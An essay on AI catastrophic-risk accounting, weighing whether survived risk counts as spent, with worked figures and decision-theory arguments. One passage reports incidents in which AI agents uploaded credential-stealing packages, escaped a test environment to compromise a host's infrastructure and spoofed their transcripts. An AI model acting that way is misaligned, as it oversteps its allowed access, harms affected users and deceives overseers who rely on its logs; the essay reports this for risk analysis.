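# Whether survived catastrophic risk counts as spent in cumulative AI risk accounting

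## What would it mean to call a survived risk spent?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the probability that an AI system causes a very large and mostly irreversible harm, such as a mass-casualty biological attack or a permanent loss of human control. The companies that build the most capable systems run some of this risk whenever they deploy a new model. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest that much of the danger could stem from a few high-stakes decisions, such as whether to deploy a finished model, and that a company necessarily accepts some risk when it makes them. Regulators in other industries often limit how much estimated risk is acceptable, but as far as the researchers could tell in 2024, AI companies had no clear limits of this kind.

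Suppose that a developer, or a whole society, agrees to run at most a certain total chance of catastrophe from AI. Several risky releases follow and no catastrophe happens. ("Release" here covers any step that exposes the world to a new AI model, including a company's internal use of the model.) Does the risk already run reduce how much the developer may run next? People who answer yes treat the earlier risk as spent, like money withdrawn from an account. People who answer no treat it as sunk, meaning that no present choice can alter it and so it has no bearing on what to do now.

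### Conditional and cumulative risk

A hypothetical developer accepts a risk budget of 10%, which means the combined chance of its releases ever causing a catastrophe must stay at or below 10%. Each release carries a 2% conditional risk, which is the chance that it causes a catastrophe given that none has happened so far.

Cumulative risk is the chance, seen from before the first release, that at least one release in the series causes a catastrophe. To find it, multiply the chances of survival and subtract the result from one. If the conditional risks are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the cumulative risk is

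1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If each release carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, the probability of surviving the first release is 0.98, and the probability of surviving the first two is 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604. Cumulative risk rises from 2% after one release to 4.0%, 5.9%, 7.8% and then 9.6% after five (1 − 0.98⁵). A sixth release raises it to 11.4% (1 − 0.98⁶), which is over the budget.

The first release adds 2 percentage points to the total risk, but the sixth adds only 1.8, because at the start there is a 9.6% chance that a catastrophe happens before the sixth release. Once five releases have passed safely, that chance no longer applies, and whoever decides about the sixth faces a conditional risk of 2%, the same as for the first.

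Adding up the percentages is quicker than multiplying the survival probabilities, and for small risks it gives nearly the same result. A commenter objected to this shortcut under *Risk contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong that proposed tradeable permits for endangering the world, modelled on carbon permits. The commenter gave the example of pulling the trigger of a six-chambered revolver seven times in Russian roulette, with a fresh spin before each pull. Adding the risks gives a 7/6 chance of death, which is impossible, while multiplying gives 72%. The proposer replied that the difference is negligible when the probabilities are small. In the example here, the risks of the five releases add up to exactly the 10% budget, but multiplying leaves enough unused for a sixth release with a conditional risk of up to 1 − 0.90/0.98⁵, or 0.43%.

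The example makes two assumptions. The first is that a release that has passed without disaster can do no further harm, which is optimistic for models that stay in use. The second is that the developer still estimates a 2% risk for the sixth release, the same as for the first, after learning what it could from the first five. If the developer had concluded from five safe releases that the sixth carried only a 0.4% risk, the sixth would fit the budget and there would be no puzzle.

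*CENTRY* (2026), a framework for continually estimating an AI system's risk, uses "risk budget" in a different sense. The designer divides the budget among the system's data, hardware and models, with a check at every instant on how much of it is in use. That budget limits one system's risk at any one moment, while the 10% in the example limits risk over a whole history.

### Two rules for release six

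A developer with a budget of this kind could keep a cumulative ledger, a running record of the risk it assigned to each past release, and compare the total with the 10%. After five releases the total is 9.6%. What the developer may do next depends on whether the rule counts survived risk as spent.

Under a carry-forward rule, the developer subtracts past risk from what later releases may use, so release six is not allowed. The rule blocks the sixth model only because of its place in the order. If the developer had released it first, the rule would have allowed it and blocked a different model. To keep releasing under this rule, a developer has to make its models safer, and quickly. It could, for instance, use no more than half of the remaining allowance each time, which means 5% for the first release, then roughly 2.5%, then roughly 1.25%. *Risk contracts* does this calculation for a chain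 of AI systems in which each one builds its successor. If every extra unit of safety work halves the risk, each system needs one more unit of work than the one before it, and the total effort grows with the square of the number of systems.

A reset rule gives every release, or every period, a fresh allowance, regardless of the risk the developer has already run. If each release uses an allowance of 2%, the rule permits both the sixth release and the sixtieth, even though cumulative risk passes 50% at the thirty-fifth. With any constant allowance that developers keep using, cumulative risk eventually exceeds any limit below 100%.

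Most familiar safety limits are set per unit of time. Koessler and colleagues note that aviation states its thresholds per flight-hour and nuclear power per reactor-year, and they suggest that twelve months might suit AI because it matches the business year. They add that thresholds for shorter periods should be stricter, since a shorter period carries a smaller fraction of the overall risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk tolerance as the aggregate level of risk that society will accept from AI systems, but its example is an annual limit of no more than a 10% chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Five years at that limit would bring the chance of at least one such event to 41%. Risk can also accumulate when developers compare each new model only with the most dangerous models already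 available, because each one can look incrementally safe while the total becomes unacceptable. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* examines this problem.

Both rules already had defenders in the LessWrong discussion. The commenter who used the revolver example held that "the budget replenishes" once a person has survived a danger unharmed. The proposer disagreed, saying that a risk budget goes down by the best estimate of the risk taken, however things turned out.

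### A cap of 1% a month

The current proposal closest to this question is in *How to pace the US frontier*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026. The post sets out four ways to slow AI development deliberately within the United States. Three set rules that auditors can check by counting or dating: a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, and a delay before companies may use a new model for AI research. The fourth limits risk itself. In the group's example, companies must incur less than a 1% risk per month of an existential outcome, such as the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

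AI Futures Project considers this fourth option the best in principle, though it needs more preparation and depends on competent execution. Third-party assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk over a specific future period, and the company's figure would be a weighted average of their estimates. The group argues that the assessments must be made in advance because checking afterwards is no use when a single failure is irreversible.

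The post has no provision for carrying risk over from one month to the next, so a company can neither save unused risk for later nor lose allowance because it ran close to the limit before. The group expects the threshold to change, for instance if China regulates its own companies or speeds up, but the adjustment does not depend on a company's past exposure. A company that ran a 0.9% risk in each of the past twelve months would therefore start the thirteenth with the same 1% allowance as a company that ran almost none. This is in effect a monthly reset rule, although the group does not present it as one or argue for that feature.

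The cap allows considerable risk to accumulate over time. The table gives the cumulative risk if each company runs a risk of exactly 1% every month. The last column also assumes that the three companies' risks are independent.

| Time under the cap | One company | Three companies |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 11.4% | 30.4% |
| 18 months | 16.5% | 41.9% |
| 30 months | 26.0% | 59.5% |

These figures are upper limits on the risk companies could run while obeying the rule, not forecasts. They also assume that the companies' risks are independent. If all the companies' models shared the same flaw, so that either all of them were dangerous or none were, the figure for three companies would fall towards the figure for one.

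The 18-month row matters because the 1% figure seems to assume that duration. For the sake of example, AI Futures Project supposes that the dangerous stretch of development, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task, would last 1.5 years at full speed and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. Regulation of the fourth kind might cut that to around 40%, which the group says averages roughly 1% per month when spread over three companies. The numbers fit if the stretch still lasts 18 months, since three companies at 1% a month would then run a combined risk of 41.9%. But the proposal's purpose is to slow AI development, and elsewhere in the post the group estimates that the United States acting alone could delay it by at most a year or so. With that year added, the stretch lasts 30 months and the same cap allows a combined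 risk of 59.5%. The monthly figure was derived from a total, but the rule doesn't hold companies to that total if development takes longer.

The group expects the early months to be less dangerous than the later ones, so it would set the monthly maximum above the average. Companies that used the full maximum every month would run more risk than the table shows. The group describes even 1% as enormously high in one sense, and contrasts it with the US aviation standard of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours.

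The economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) builds a model around this proposal and compares the two kinds of limit. It uses the hazard rate, which is the chance per month of catastrophe given that none has happened yet. This is conditional risk in continuous form, and hazards can be added over time. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year makes a cumulative hazard of 0.12, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. Because hazards add, a ledger in these units needs only subtraction, which avoids the revolver problem. The 10% budget becomes a cumulative hazard of 0.105, each 2% release uses 0.020, and the sixth release still exceeds the budget.

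Gan's scenario uses the forecasting group's judgments: 18 months at full speed, a 75% chance of catastrophe, three companies, and room for about a year of delay before a rival country catches up. His ceiling on the hazard, however, is 0.0492 a month rather than 1%. It covers the three companies together, or about 1.6% each, and he set it so that a lab slowing down just enough to obey it would use up exactly the year of delay. A hazard that stayed at the ceiling for the full 30 months would add up to about 1.48, which corresponds to a 77.2% probability of catastrophe. The ceiling and the deadline together guarantee no tighter limit on the total, so Gan writes that a monthly ceiling bounds the probability "only loosely".

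The risk in Gan's simulations is much lower than the ceiling allows. In one policy, the lab spends a year putting all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path a year late, with its spare computing power still going to safety. The probability of catastrophe is 2% if safety research is as productive as he assumes, and 8% if it is about 0.69 times as productive. The hazard stays well under the ceiling for most of the period, so the ceiling's guarantee is a poor guide to the actual outcome. It does show how loosely a monthly limit bounds the total risk when nobody knows how well the safety work will go. Gan observes that a cumulative-hazard budget would bound the probability directly. It would still face the same deadline, because producing the knowledge that lowers the hazard takes time. He stresses that all these figures rest on judgments, and he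 offers none of them as an estimate.

In Gan's model, the regulator commits to a rule at the outset and never reconsiders it. The problem of survived risk arises when someone can reconsider the rule. Suppose the 10% budget is in force, five releases have caused no harm, and the developer has a sixth ready.

On one view, the 9.6% is sunk, because the developer can't change what those five releases risked and can only prevent a future catastrophe. If a 2% risk was worth taking for the first release, and the sixth offers as much benefit for the same risk, the developer should go ahead.

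On the other view, the 10% limit applied to the whole series, and without a running total the developer can justify every release as if it were the first. The 9.6% is therefore spent, and the developer should keep to the ledger as a commitment device (an advance arrangement that makes a plan harder to abandon) and hold back the sixth release until its risk fits within the remaining 0.43%.

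## Why does forward-looking decision theory treat survived risk as sunk?

The developer with five safe releases behind it can release its sixth model or hold it back. Standard decision theory compares the two options by expected utility: give each possible outcome a number for how good it is, multiply each number by the outcome's probability, and add up the results. Let W be the value of the future if the developer holds back. A release adds a gain, g, if it goes well. With probability r it causes a catastrophe, after which the future is worth nothing. Holding back is then worth W and releasing is worth (1 − r)(W + g), so releasing is better when

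(1 − r)(W + g) > W, or equivalently g > rW/(1 − r).

If W is 100 and r is 2%, the gain has to be more than 2.04 (2 divided by 0.98). The formula has no term for the number of earlier releases or the risk they carried, so the threshold is the same for the first release and the sixth, as long as the future is worth 100 both times.

### The same comparison, made at the start

Someone who favours a ledger could object that this calculation starts too late. The developer adopted its 10% budget before the first release, so perhaps it should compare its options as they stood then, before it had taken any of the early risks.

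Counting the survived risk changes the expected values but not which plan is better. The chance of getting through five releases is 90.4%. Suppose the sixth model offers a gain of 2.5. Stopping after five releases has an expected value of 0.904 × 100, or 90.4, while going on to the sixth has an expected value of 0.904 × 0.98 × 102.5, or 90.8. In the remaining 9.6% of cases, one of the first five releases causes a catastrophe and both plans are worth nothing.

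Both totals contain the factor 0.904, the probability of having survived so far. Dividing by it gives 100 for stopping and 100.45 for going on, the values the developer faces after the fifth release. Dividing both totals by the same positive number can't change which is larger, so the early risk only shrinks the difference between the plans, from 0.45 to 0.41.

The cancellation also holds if a catastrophe scores below zero. If a catastrophe is as bad as the future is good, so that it scores −100, the threshold rises to 4.08 for both the first and the sixth release. The rise is the same because the possibility of an early catastrophe lowers the expected score of both plans by 9.6 units.

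### The premises

Expected utility theory adds up probability-weighted values, so the chance of reaching the sixth decision multiplies the value of everything that can happen afterwards and therefore cancels. It might not cancel under a theory that gave extra weight to the worst outcomes.

Separability lets the developer ignore what might have happened but did not. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) defines it as the principle that outcomes in different states of the world contribute independently to the value of an uncertain option. The paper's example is a commuter who doesn't know whether it will rain. If cycling and taking the train would turn out equally well on a dry day, and the train is better on a wet one, the commuter should take the train. Just as the commuter can ignore the dry day, the developer can ignore histories in which an early release causes a catastrophe,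 because planning to release a sixth model and planning to withhold it have the same outcome if nobody survives to carry out either plan. The statistician Leonard Savage made a version of separability, the sure-thing principle, an axiom of his theory of rational choice.

Consequentialism in decision theory is the principle that a person at any point in a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events, should consider only the branches that still lie ahead. After five safe releases, the developer can either hold back or take a 2% risk for a gain. A developer that had never released anything, but had the same model and the same future at stake, would face the same remaining tree, so the two should make the same choice.

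In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond, in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derived separability from conditions on how people behave in decision trees, so it need not be assumed directly. His later paper *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* summarises the conditions. A person must behave in some definite way in every finite decision tree. Their choice at any point must be the same whether that point belongs to a larger tree or starts its own. And it must be possible to explain the results of their behaviour as a choice of the desirable results from the feasible ones in the tree, so that only consequences matter.

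Hammond proved that such a person ranks all gambles in a consistent order, and that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, never changes which of the two ranks higher, which is separability stated in terms of probabilities. If the person's behaviour also doesn't jump when probabilities change slightly, they maximize expected utility. A carry-forward rule conflicts with Hammond's requirement about trees and their parts. If the sixth decision were a tree of its own, the developer would have its whole 10% budget and could release the model, but when the same decision is part of the longer tree, the developer can't.

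Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, reaches the same principles by asking what someone would have to do to avoid consequences they could have predicted they would regret. By regret he means recognising a mistake that should have been apparent beforehand, so bad luck after a well-chosen gamble doesn't count. On this standard, a developer that released on good odds and caused a catastrophe made no mistake in choosing. A developer that follows a ledger and withholds a sixth model with a gain of 2.5 does make a mistake, because it gives up an option that it ranked higher than withholding before the first release and still ranks higher after the fifth. Anyone who still thinks the ledger is right has to reject a premise, as theories without separability do.

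### Sunk costs

Suppose a company has spent £90 million on a factory, needs another £10 million to finish it, and would earn £8 million from it once finished. It should stop, because finishing would lose another £2 million and the £90 million is gone either way. People often carry on because stopping feels like wasting the money already spent. Economists call this the sunk cost fallacy. In *Sunk Costs*, Bass describes honouring a sunk cost as treating the fact that it has been incurred as a reason for action, apart from any expected consequences.

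In the factory case, past spending is treated as a reason to continue, while in a ledger, past risk is treated as a reason to stop. The same objection applies to both, since neither the money nor the risk can change, and either mistake can lead to a real loss. If the sixth model offers a gain of 10, releasing it is worth 107.8 and holding it back is worth 100, so a developer that follows its ledger gives up 7.8.

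Ignoring the past can also make a developer more careful. After already running a 9.6% risk, its managers might feel that another 2% hardly matters. Hammond quotes a similar example from Savage, in which a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the extra seems small beside the total. He then realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay that much for a radio. A forward-looking developer likewise has to ask whether the sixth release by itself is worth a 2% chance of catastrophe, without comparing that 2% to the 9.6% already run.

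The comparison with sunk costs has limits, though. The usual psychological explanation of the fallacy is a reluctance to accept a loss, but a developer whose five releases all went well has lost nothing. Bass also disputes the rule that people should never honour sunk costs. He argues that if doing so were always irrational, other common and uncontroversial practices would be irrational too, and that nobody has a satisfactory way of distinguishing the two. Calling the ledger a fallacy therefore settles little, and the case against it depends on the premises behind the cancellation.

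### The Egyptology objection

Moral philosophers have a related objection to theories that let the distant past affect present choices. They first raised it against averageism, the view that a world is as good as the average lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. Suppose the average so far is 60. Adding a person with a welfare of 55 lowers the average, so on this view it makes the world worse. If archaeologists then discovered that the ancient Egyptians were so numerous and so badly off that the true average is only 50, adding the same person would make the world better. Jeff McMahan raised this problem in 1981 and Derek Parfit in 1984, and most philosophers find it absurd that anyone should need to study Egyptology before deciding whether to have a child.

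A carry-forward rule has a similar consequence. Suppose auditors find in the developer's old records that its third release carried a risk of 8%, not the 2% everyone had estimated. The developer withdrew that model long ago, it can do no more harm, and the discovery has no bearing on any other model. Cumulative risk on the ledger still rises from 9.6% to 15.1%. The day before, 0.43% of the budget remained, so the developer could have released a model with a risk of 0.4%. Now it can't, although neither the new model nor anything it could affect has changed.

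The parallel isn't perfect. Hayden Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2024), states the intuition for events that are both unaffected by a choice and unrelated to it. The sixth release doesn't affect the earlier ones, but it is more closely related to them than to events on the Nile, since the same developer made them and exposed many of the same people. A defender of the ledger can use this difference, but would still have to explain why the relation matters when it makes no difference to what happens next.

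Wilkinson is mainly concerned with how general the principle behind the objection can be. His paper defends fanaticism, the view that for any sure benefit and any probability, however tiny, some prize is large enough that a gamble offering it at that probability is better than the sure benefit. One argument for fanaticism is that theories that deny it must sometimes rank present options differently depending on events in ancient Egypt that those options don't affect. The argument needs a principle of separability, and the most general one says that adding the same background to two options never changes which is better, even if the background is uncertain.

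Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, criticised this argument, and Wilkinson illustrates the problem with a coin toss. A St Petersburg game pays 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛ and so on. Option H is to play the game if the coin lands heads and get nothing if it lands tails. Option T is the reverse, so the two are equally good. Now add H to both as a background. H plus H pays double on heads and nothing on tails, so it gives 0 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛ and so on. T plus H always pays out one game, so it has the same payoffs and probabilities except that it gives 2 instead of 0 with probability ½. T plus H is therefore clearly better, even though the general principle implies that adding the same background to both options should leave them equally good. So the principle, fanaticism and stochastic dominance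 can't all be true. Stochastic dominance is the rule that improving some of a gamble's possible outcomes while leaving the rest unchanged makes it better.

Wilkinson applies the principle only to backgrounds that are probabilistically independent of the options, meaning that learning how the options turned out would give no evidence about the background. The coin example fails this test because the background and the options depend on the same coin. This restriction determines when someone can resist the Egyptology objection. If the auditors' discovery gives no evidence about the sixth model, the narrower principle applies and the discovery should change nothing. If the third and sixth models share a training method, the discovery is evidence that the sixth is more dangerous than the developer believed. The developer should then raise its estimate of r, which is a forward-looking reason to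 hold back and doesn't require a ledger.

The narrower principle also has a drawback, because together with stochastic dominance it implies fanaticism and almost every verdict of expected value theory, which leaves no room for caution about risk as such. But Wilkinson's proof relies on highly uncertain backgrounds with a wide spread of possible values, while the objection to the ledger only needs the principle to hold when the background is known. A forum *Summary* of Wilkinson's earlier *In Defence of Fanaticism* gives such a principle, Background Independence, under which adding the same fixed outcome to two gambles preserves their ranking.

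A planner can accept that much and still refuse fanatical gambles. Suppose the planner's utility for a total value v is −e^(−v). Adding a fixed amount to every outcome multiplies all the utilities by the same positive number, so the planner's ranking stays the same. The planner still prefers a sure benefit of 1, with a utility of −0.37, to a 1% chance of a prize of any size, because the gamble's utility never rises above −0.99.

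### Fifty acceptable releases

If a release with a gain of 2.5 and a risk of 2% is worth making once, it seems worth making again. Fifty such releases carry a cumulative risk of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 63.6%. A society could take on this risk through fifty decisions that each passed the test, even if it would never have agreed to the total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes many situations like this, in which each choice in a series seems to serve a person's aims but the series as a whole serves them badly. One is Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, a man who wears a device that runs an electric current through his body at settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to move up. Yet the highest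 settings are agony, and he would rather be at 0 than at 1,000.

On the forward-looking view, a good planner wouldn't make all fifty releases, because it would raise its value for the future, W, above 100 as releases succeeded. If each successful release adds 2.5 to W, then after nine of them W is 122.5, and a catastrophe would destroy all of it. Making the tenth release has an expected value of 0.98 × 125, which is also 122.5, so the planner has no reason to make it. By the fiftieth, W would be 222.5 and the gain would have to exceed 4.54. A planner that approves that release because 2.5 is more than 2.04 is still using the original W of 100.

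Expected future releases also affect today's decision. If the developer expects later models to raise the value of its future from 100 to 120, a catastrophe today would prevent those gains too. The gain needed to justify today's release then rises from 2.04 to 2.45, so a model with a gain of 2.3 would no longer qualify.

The table shows how many releases such a planner would make if the risk is always 2%, the future is initially worth 100 and every release adds the same gain. The last column gives the expected value of a plan to make all fifty releases.

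| Gain per release | Releases made | Cumulative risk | Expected value of that plan | Expected value of fifty releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 2 | 4.0% | 100.1 | 74.7 |
| 2.5 | 9 | 16.6% | 102.1 | 81.9 |
| 3 | 16 | 27.6% | 107.1 | 91.0 |
| 4 | 24 | 38.4% | 120.7 | 109.3 |

The planner makes the nth release only if n is less than 50 − 100/g, so under these assumptions it never makes the fiftieth, however large the gain. It compares whole plans without limiting total risk in advance, so the total risk it accepts is that of the best plan.

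The planner can also rely on itself to stop. It works backwards from the last possible release, using what it would choose there to decide about the one before. Sarin and Wakker (1998) note that an expected utility maximiser's initial plan matches the choices it makes when it reaches each later decision. The self-torturer has no such plan because his preferences are circular. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. Expected utility rules out circular preferences because it gives every plan a single number.

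### When the reply is enough

The reply works well for a single decision-maker who bears all the consequences, has good estimates of the gains and risks, can foresee the later releases, and can stop. Under those conditions a ledger adds nothing, and the developer should make the sixth release if the gain justifies the risk.

Real decisions can fall short of this in several ways. A developer might receive the whole gain from a release but bear only part of the loss. If it counts just 40 of the 100 units at stake, its threshold falls to 0.82, and it will make releases that leave everyone else worse off. Small errors in the estimates also matter. A gain of 2.5 justifies a risk of 2%, but if the true risk is 2.5%, the gain must be 2.56. Later releases may also be impossible to foresee, and a developer can hardly work backwards from models nobody has thought of yet. Hammond's theory concerns decision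 trees that lay out the possible consequences in advance, and he leaves aside consequences that a person's tree omitted.

Even a perfect planner stops only if the gains eventually fail to outweigh the risk, which depends on how the gains grow. Suppose each release makes the future 2.5% better, instead of adding a fixed 2.5. The gain then grows as fast as the stakes, so every release multiplies expected value by 0.98 × 1.025, or 1.0045. Fifty releases have an expected value of 125, with the same 63.6% chance of catastrophe. Five hundred have an expected value of 944, although the chance of surviving them is about 1 in 24,000. The planner never has a reason to stop, and almost all of the plan's expected value comes from a tiny chance of an enormous payoff.

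Fanaticism endorses this kind of choice. Someone who finds it unacceptable can cap the value of any future. With a cap of 200, the planner stops after 28 releases, at a cumulative risk of 43.2%. This solution is still forward-looking, because the cap applies to outcomes and ignores how much risk the developer has already run. It also brings back Wilkinson's argument that anyone who denies fanaticism has to give up either stochastic dominance or his narrower version of separability.

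This argument won't satisfy someone who meant the 10% budget literally. With equal gains of 2.5, the best plan includes nine releases and a 16.6% chance of catastrophe, and the developer would choose it both before the first release and after the fifth. A forward-looking planner would therefore see a 10% limit as stopping too early. Defending the limit requires a reason to care about the total probability of catastrophe beyond its effect on the plan's expected value.

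## What does a past release leave behind that must still be counted?

The forward-looking argument for ignoring past risk, that no present choice can change it, applies only to the part of a past release that is over. A model that launched without disaster may still be running, and copies of it may be running where the developer can't reach them. Safe launches are also evidence about how dangerous the next one will be, and they may have changed what the next one puts at stake. A developer that leaves survived risk out of its total still has to account for all of this.

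### Risk that continues after the launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have been the first to separate step risk from state risk, in *Superintelligence* (2014). EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a step risk arises from moving into a new state, while a state risk comes from being in one. Asteroids pose a state risk. One of a certain size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because the exposure lasts a year longer. A step risk generally doesn't depend on how long the step takes.

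The forum entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk, but it is referring to humanity's whole transition to advanced AI. A single release carries a step risk at launch, because nobody fully knows the model's properties. It also carries a state risk for as long as the model stays in use, because in any month someone may find a new way to misuse it, or it may encounter a situation that nobody tested.

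Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts both kinds into one formula for the hazard at any moment:

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S).

Here h is the state hazard of having a model of the current capability in use, k is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. If a lab pauses its capability research, the speed is zero and the step hazard stops, but the state hazard continues and falls only as safety knowledge grows. Gan assumes, without measurements to support the split, that the two hazards contribute equally to the total at full speed. He also counts hazard only until the end of the dangerous stretch of development, so he in effect assumes that every past step is harmless after that.

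Suppose the developer with the 10% budget makes a release with a 2% total risk, half from the launch and half building up evenly over two years of use. The launch then carries a 1% risk, and use carries a 1.01% risk if the launch is survived (1 − 0.99 × 0.9899 ≈ 2%). Just after a safe launch, the developer has survived the 1% risk and still faces the 1.01%. After a safe year of use, it has survived 1.50% and still faces 0.51%. A forward-looking developer can ignore the 1.50% but has to count the 0.51%.

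If all five releases have reached this point, their remaining risks combine to 2.5%, and the other 7.3% has passed. Adding a sixth release with a 2% risk raises the chance of a future catastrophe to 4.5%. A developer that ignored its earlier releases would count only 2%, and one that followed the ledger would count 11.4%. The 4.5% is the right figure for anyone who cares only about the future.

The remaining 2.5% risk doesn't always change the decision about the sixth model. If the developer can't affect this risk and it is independent of the new model, it multiplies the value of releasing and of holding back by the same 0.975, so it cancels just as past risk did. It matters when the developer can reduce it. A model that the developer still runs for customers carries a risk of about 0.042% a month, so with a future worth 100, keeping it in service has to bring a benefit of at least 0.042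 a month, which a model that was worth launching might not do.

The sixth release could also reduce the old risk. If customers moved to the new model, the developer could shut down one of the old ones and remove its 0.51% risk. The gain needed to justify the sixth release would then fall from 2.04 to 1.52.

Safety research can also reduce the remaining risk. In Gan's model, a year of it at the baseline pace multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36. If the same factor applied to an old model still in use, its 0.51% risk would fall to 0.18%. The amount to carry forward is therefore the current estimate of the remaining risk, which may be quite different from the unspent part of the original estimate.

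### Open and closed entries

A past release leaves risk to count if it can still cause a catastrophe. Whether it can depends largely on what has happened to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

| What happened after the launch | How harm could still come | When the entry closes |
|---|---|---|
| The developer still serves the model | Misuse or failure in any month of use | When the developer ends access, if nothing else is left behind |
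| The developer ended access and nobody else has a copy | Only through what users made or learned with the model | At once, if they made and learned nothing dangerous |
| The developer published the weights | Anyone can run and modify a copy | Probably never |
| Someone stole the weights | The thief can run a copy in secret | Probably never, and the developer may not know that it is open |
| The model tampered with other systems | Hidden code or stolen passwords take effect later | When someone finds and repairs the damage |
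| The model spread dangerous knowledge | People use the knowledge without the model | When defences make the knowledge useless |

Only an entry of the kind in the second row might be closed immediately. The two-year limit in the earlier example doesn't apply to published weights, because the developer can't end access to them. At the same 0.042% a month, ten years of use would carry a risk of about 5%, more than the 2% originally counted for the whole release. The real rate could fall as defences improve or rise as people learn to modify the model, and a single figure recorded at launch doesn't account for either change.

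An open entry can also look closed because nobody has discovered what happened. In May 2026, OpenAI agents uploaded hundreds of packages to the registry where Ruby programmers share code, and some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. In June, an Australian government health portal was breached. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, both incidents came to light later than the July attack in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

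None of these incidents was a catastrophe in the sense used here. They are relevant because, for weeks, an outsider keeping a ledger would have had no reason to suspect that anything had gone wrong in May or June. If any of the packages did steal credentials, someone might still be able to use them. Radiation poses a similar problem, since a dose can cause cancer years later.

The developer's own records may not settle the matter either. LawAI notes that some agents in the July incident spoofed their transcripts, the logs of what they had done. A developer that closes an entry because the logs look clean is relying on records that a capable model might have altered.

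Regulators may know even less. LawAI explains that California's law on frontier AI requires developers to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft causes death or bodily injury. A foreign government could therefore steal a model without the developer having to tell California. LawAI recommends making such thefts reportable as soon as they occur and requiring developers to preserve evidence of any incident for five years. A ledger would need a similar waiting period before closing an entry, and it could never close the entry for a model with published weights.

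### Survival as evidence

So far, each release has carried a known 2% risk. In practice the developer has to estimate the risk, and a record of safe releases should affect the estimate. Suppose that before the first release the developer thinks it equally likely that all its models carry a 2% risk or that they all carry a 20% risk. The expected risk of the first release is then 11%.

If the risk per release is 2%, the chance of five safe releases is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%. If the risk is 20%, the chance is 0.8⁵, or 32.8%. Bayes' theorem weights each hypothesis by how probable it made the evidence. Because the two hypotheses were equally likely at first, the probability that the risk is 20% is now 0.328/(0.904 + 0.328), or 26.6%. The expected risk of the sixth release is therefore 0.734 × 2% + 0.266 × 20%, or 6.8%.

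| Safe releases so far | Probability that the risk is 20% | Expected risk of the next release | Cumulative risk run so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 11.0% | 0% |
| 1 | 44.9% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 35.2% | 8.3% | 27.3% |
| 5 | 26.6% | 6.8% | 38.4% |
| 10 | 11.6% | 4.1% | 53.8% |
| 20 | 1.7% | 2.3% | 66.0% |

The last two columns move in opposite directions. Each safe release adds to the total on the ledger, which makes the carry-forward rule stricter, but it also gives the developer reason to think the next release is less dangerous. If the future is worth 100, a model needs a gain of 12.4 to justify being the first release but only 7.3 to justify being the sixth. A developer that held back a model with a gain of 10 at the start could therefore reasonably release it later.

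The safe outcomes also change the estimated risk of the past releases. Before the first release, the chance that at least one of the five would cause a catastrophe was 38.4%. The developer now puts a probability of 73.4% on the lower figure, so its best estimate of the risk from those five releases is 24.9%, the same as for five more like them. Cumulative accounting requires a rule for which estimate to keep. Keeping the first counts more risk than the developer now believes it took, while keeping the second means that each safe release reduces the risk recorded for earlier ones.

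Five safe releases are much weaker evidence when both hypotheses involve a small risk. If the risk is either 2% or 0.2%, the probability of the higher figure falls only from 50% to 47.7%, and the expected risk from 1.10% to 1.06%. It would take 56 safe releases to shift belief as far as five did in the first example. A short record can make a very high risk unlikely but can hardly distinguish a risk that might be tolerable from one ten times smaller.

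Past releases that could still cause a catastrophe weaken the evidence further. Suppose that half of the catastrophes a release might cause would take too long to develop for anyone to have seen them yet. The chance of a clean record so far is then 0.99⁵ on the lower hypothesis and 0.9⁵ on the higher one, and the expected risk of another release falls only to 8.9%, rather than 6.8%. The update also assumes that the sixth model resembles the first five. If there is a one-in-four chance that it works too differently for the record to apply, the expected risk rises from 6.8% to 7.8%. A big increase in capability could make the record almost irrelevant.

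### The anthropic shadow

Scientists use the frequency of past events to estimate the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this record understates the frequency of events that destroy observers, because anyone able to study it must live in a history in which observers survived. Applied to AI, the argument would mean that survivors can learn little about the risk of extinction from five safe releases, since any developer able to look back will find that no extinction has occurred.

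The argument doesn't apply to catastrophes that leave survivors. Survivors of a biological attack that killed millions would know about it, so the developer can update normally for a large part of what its budget covers.

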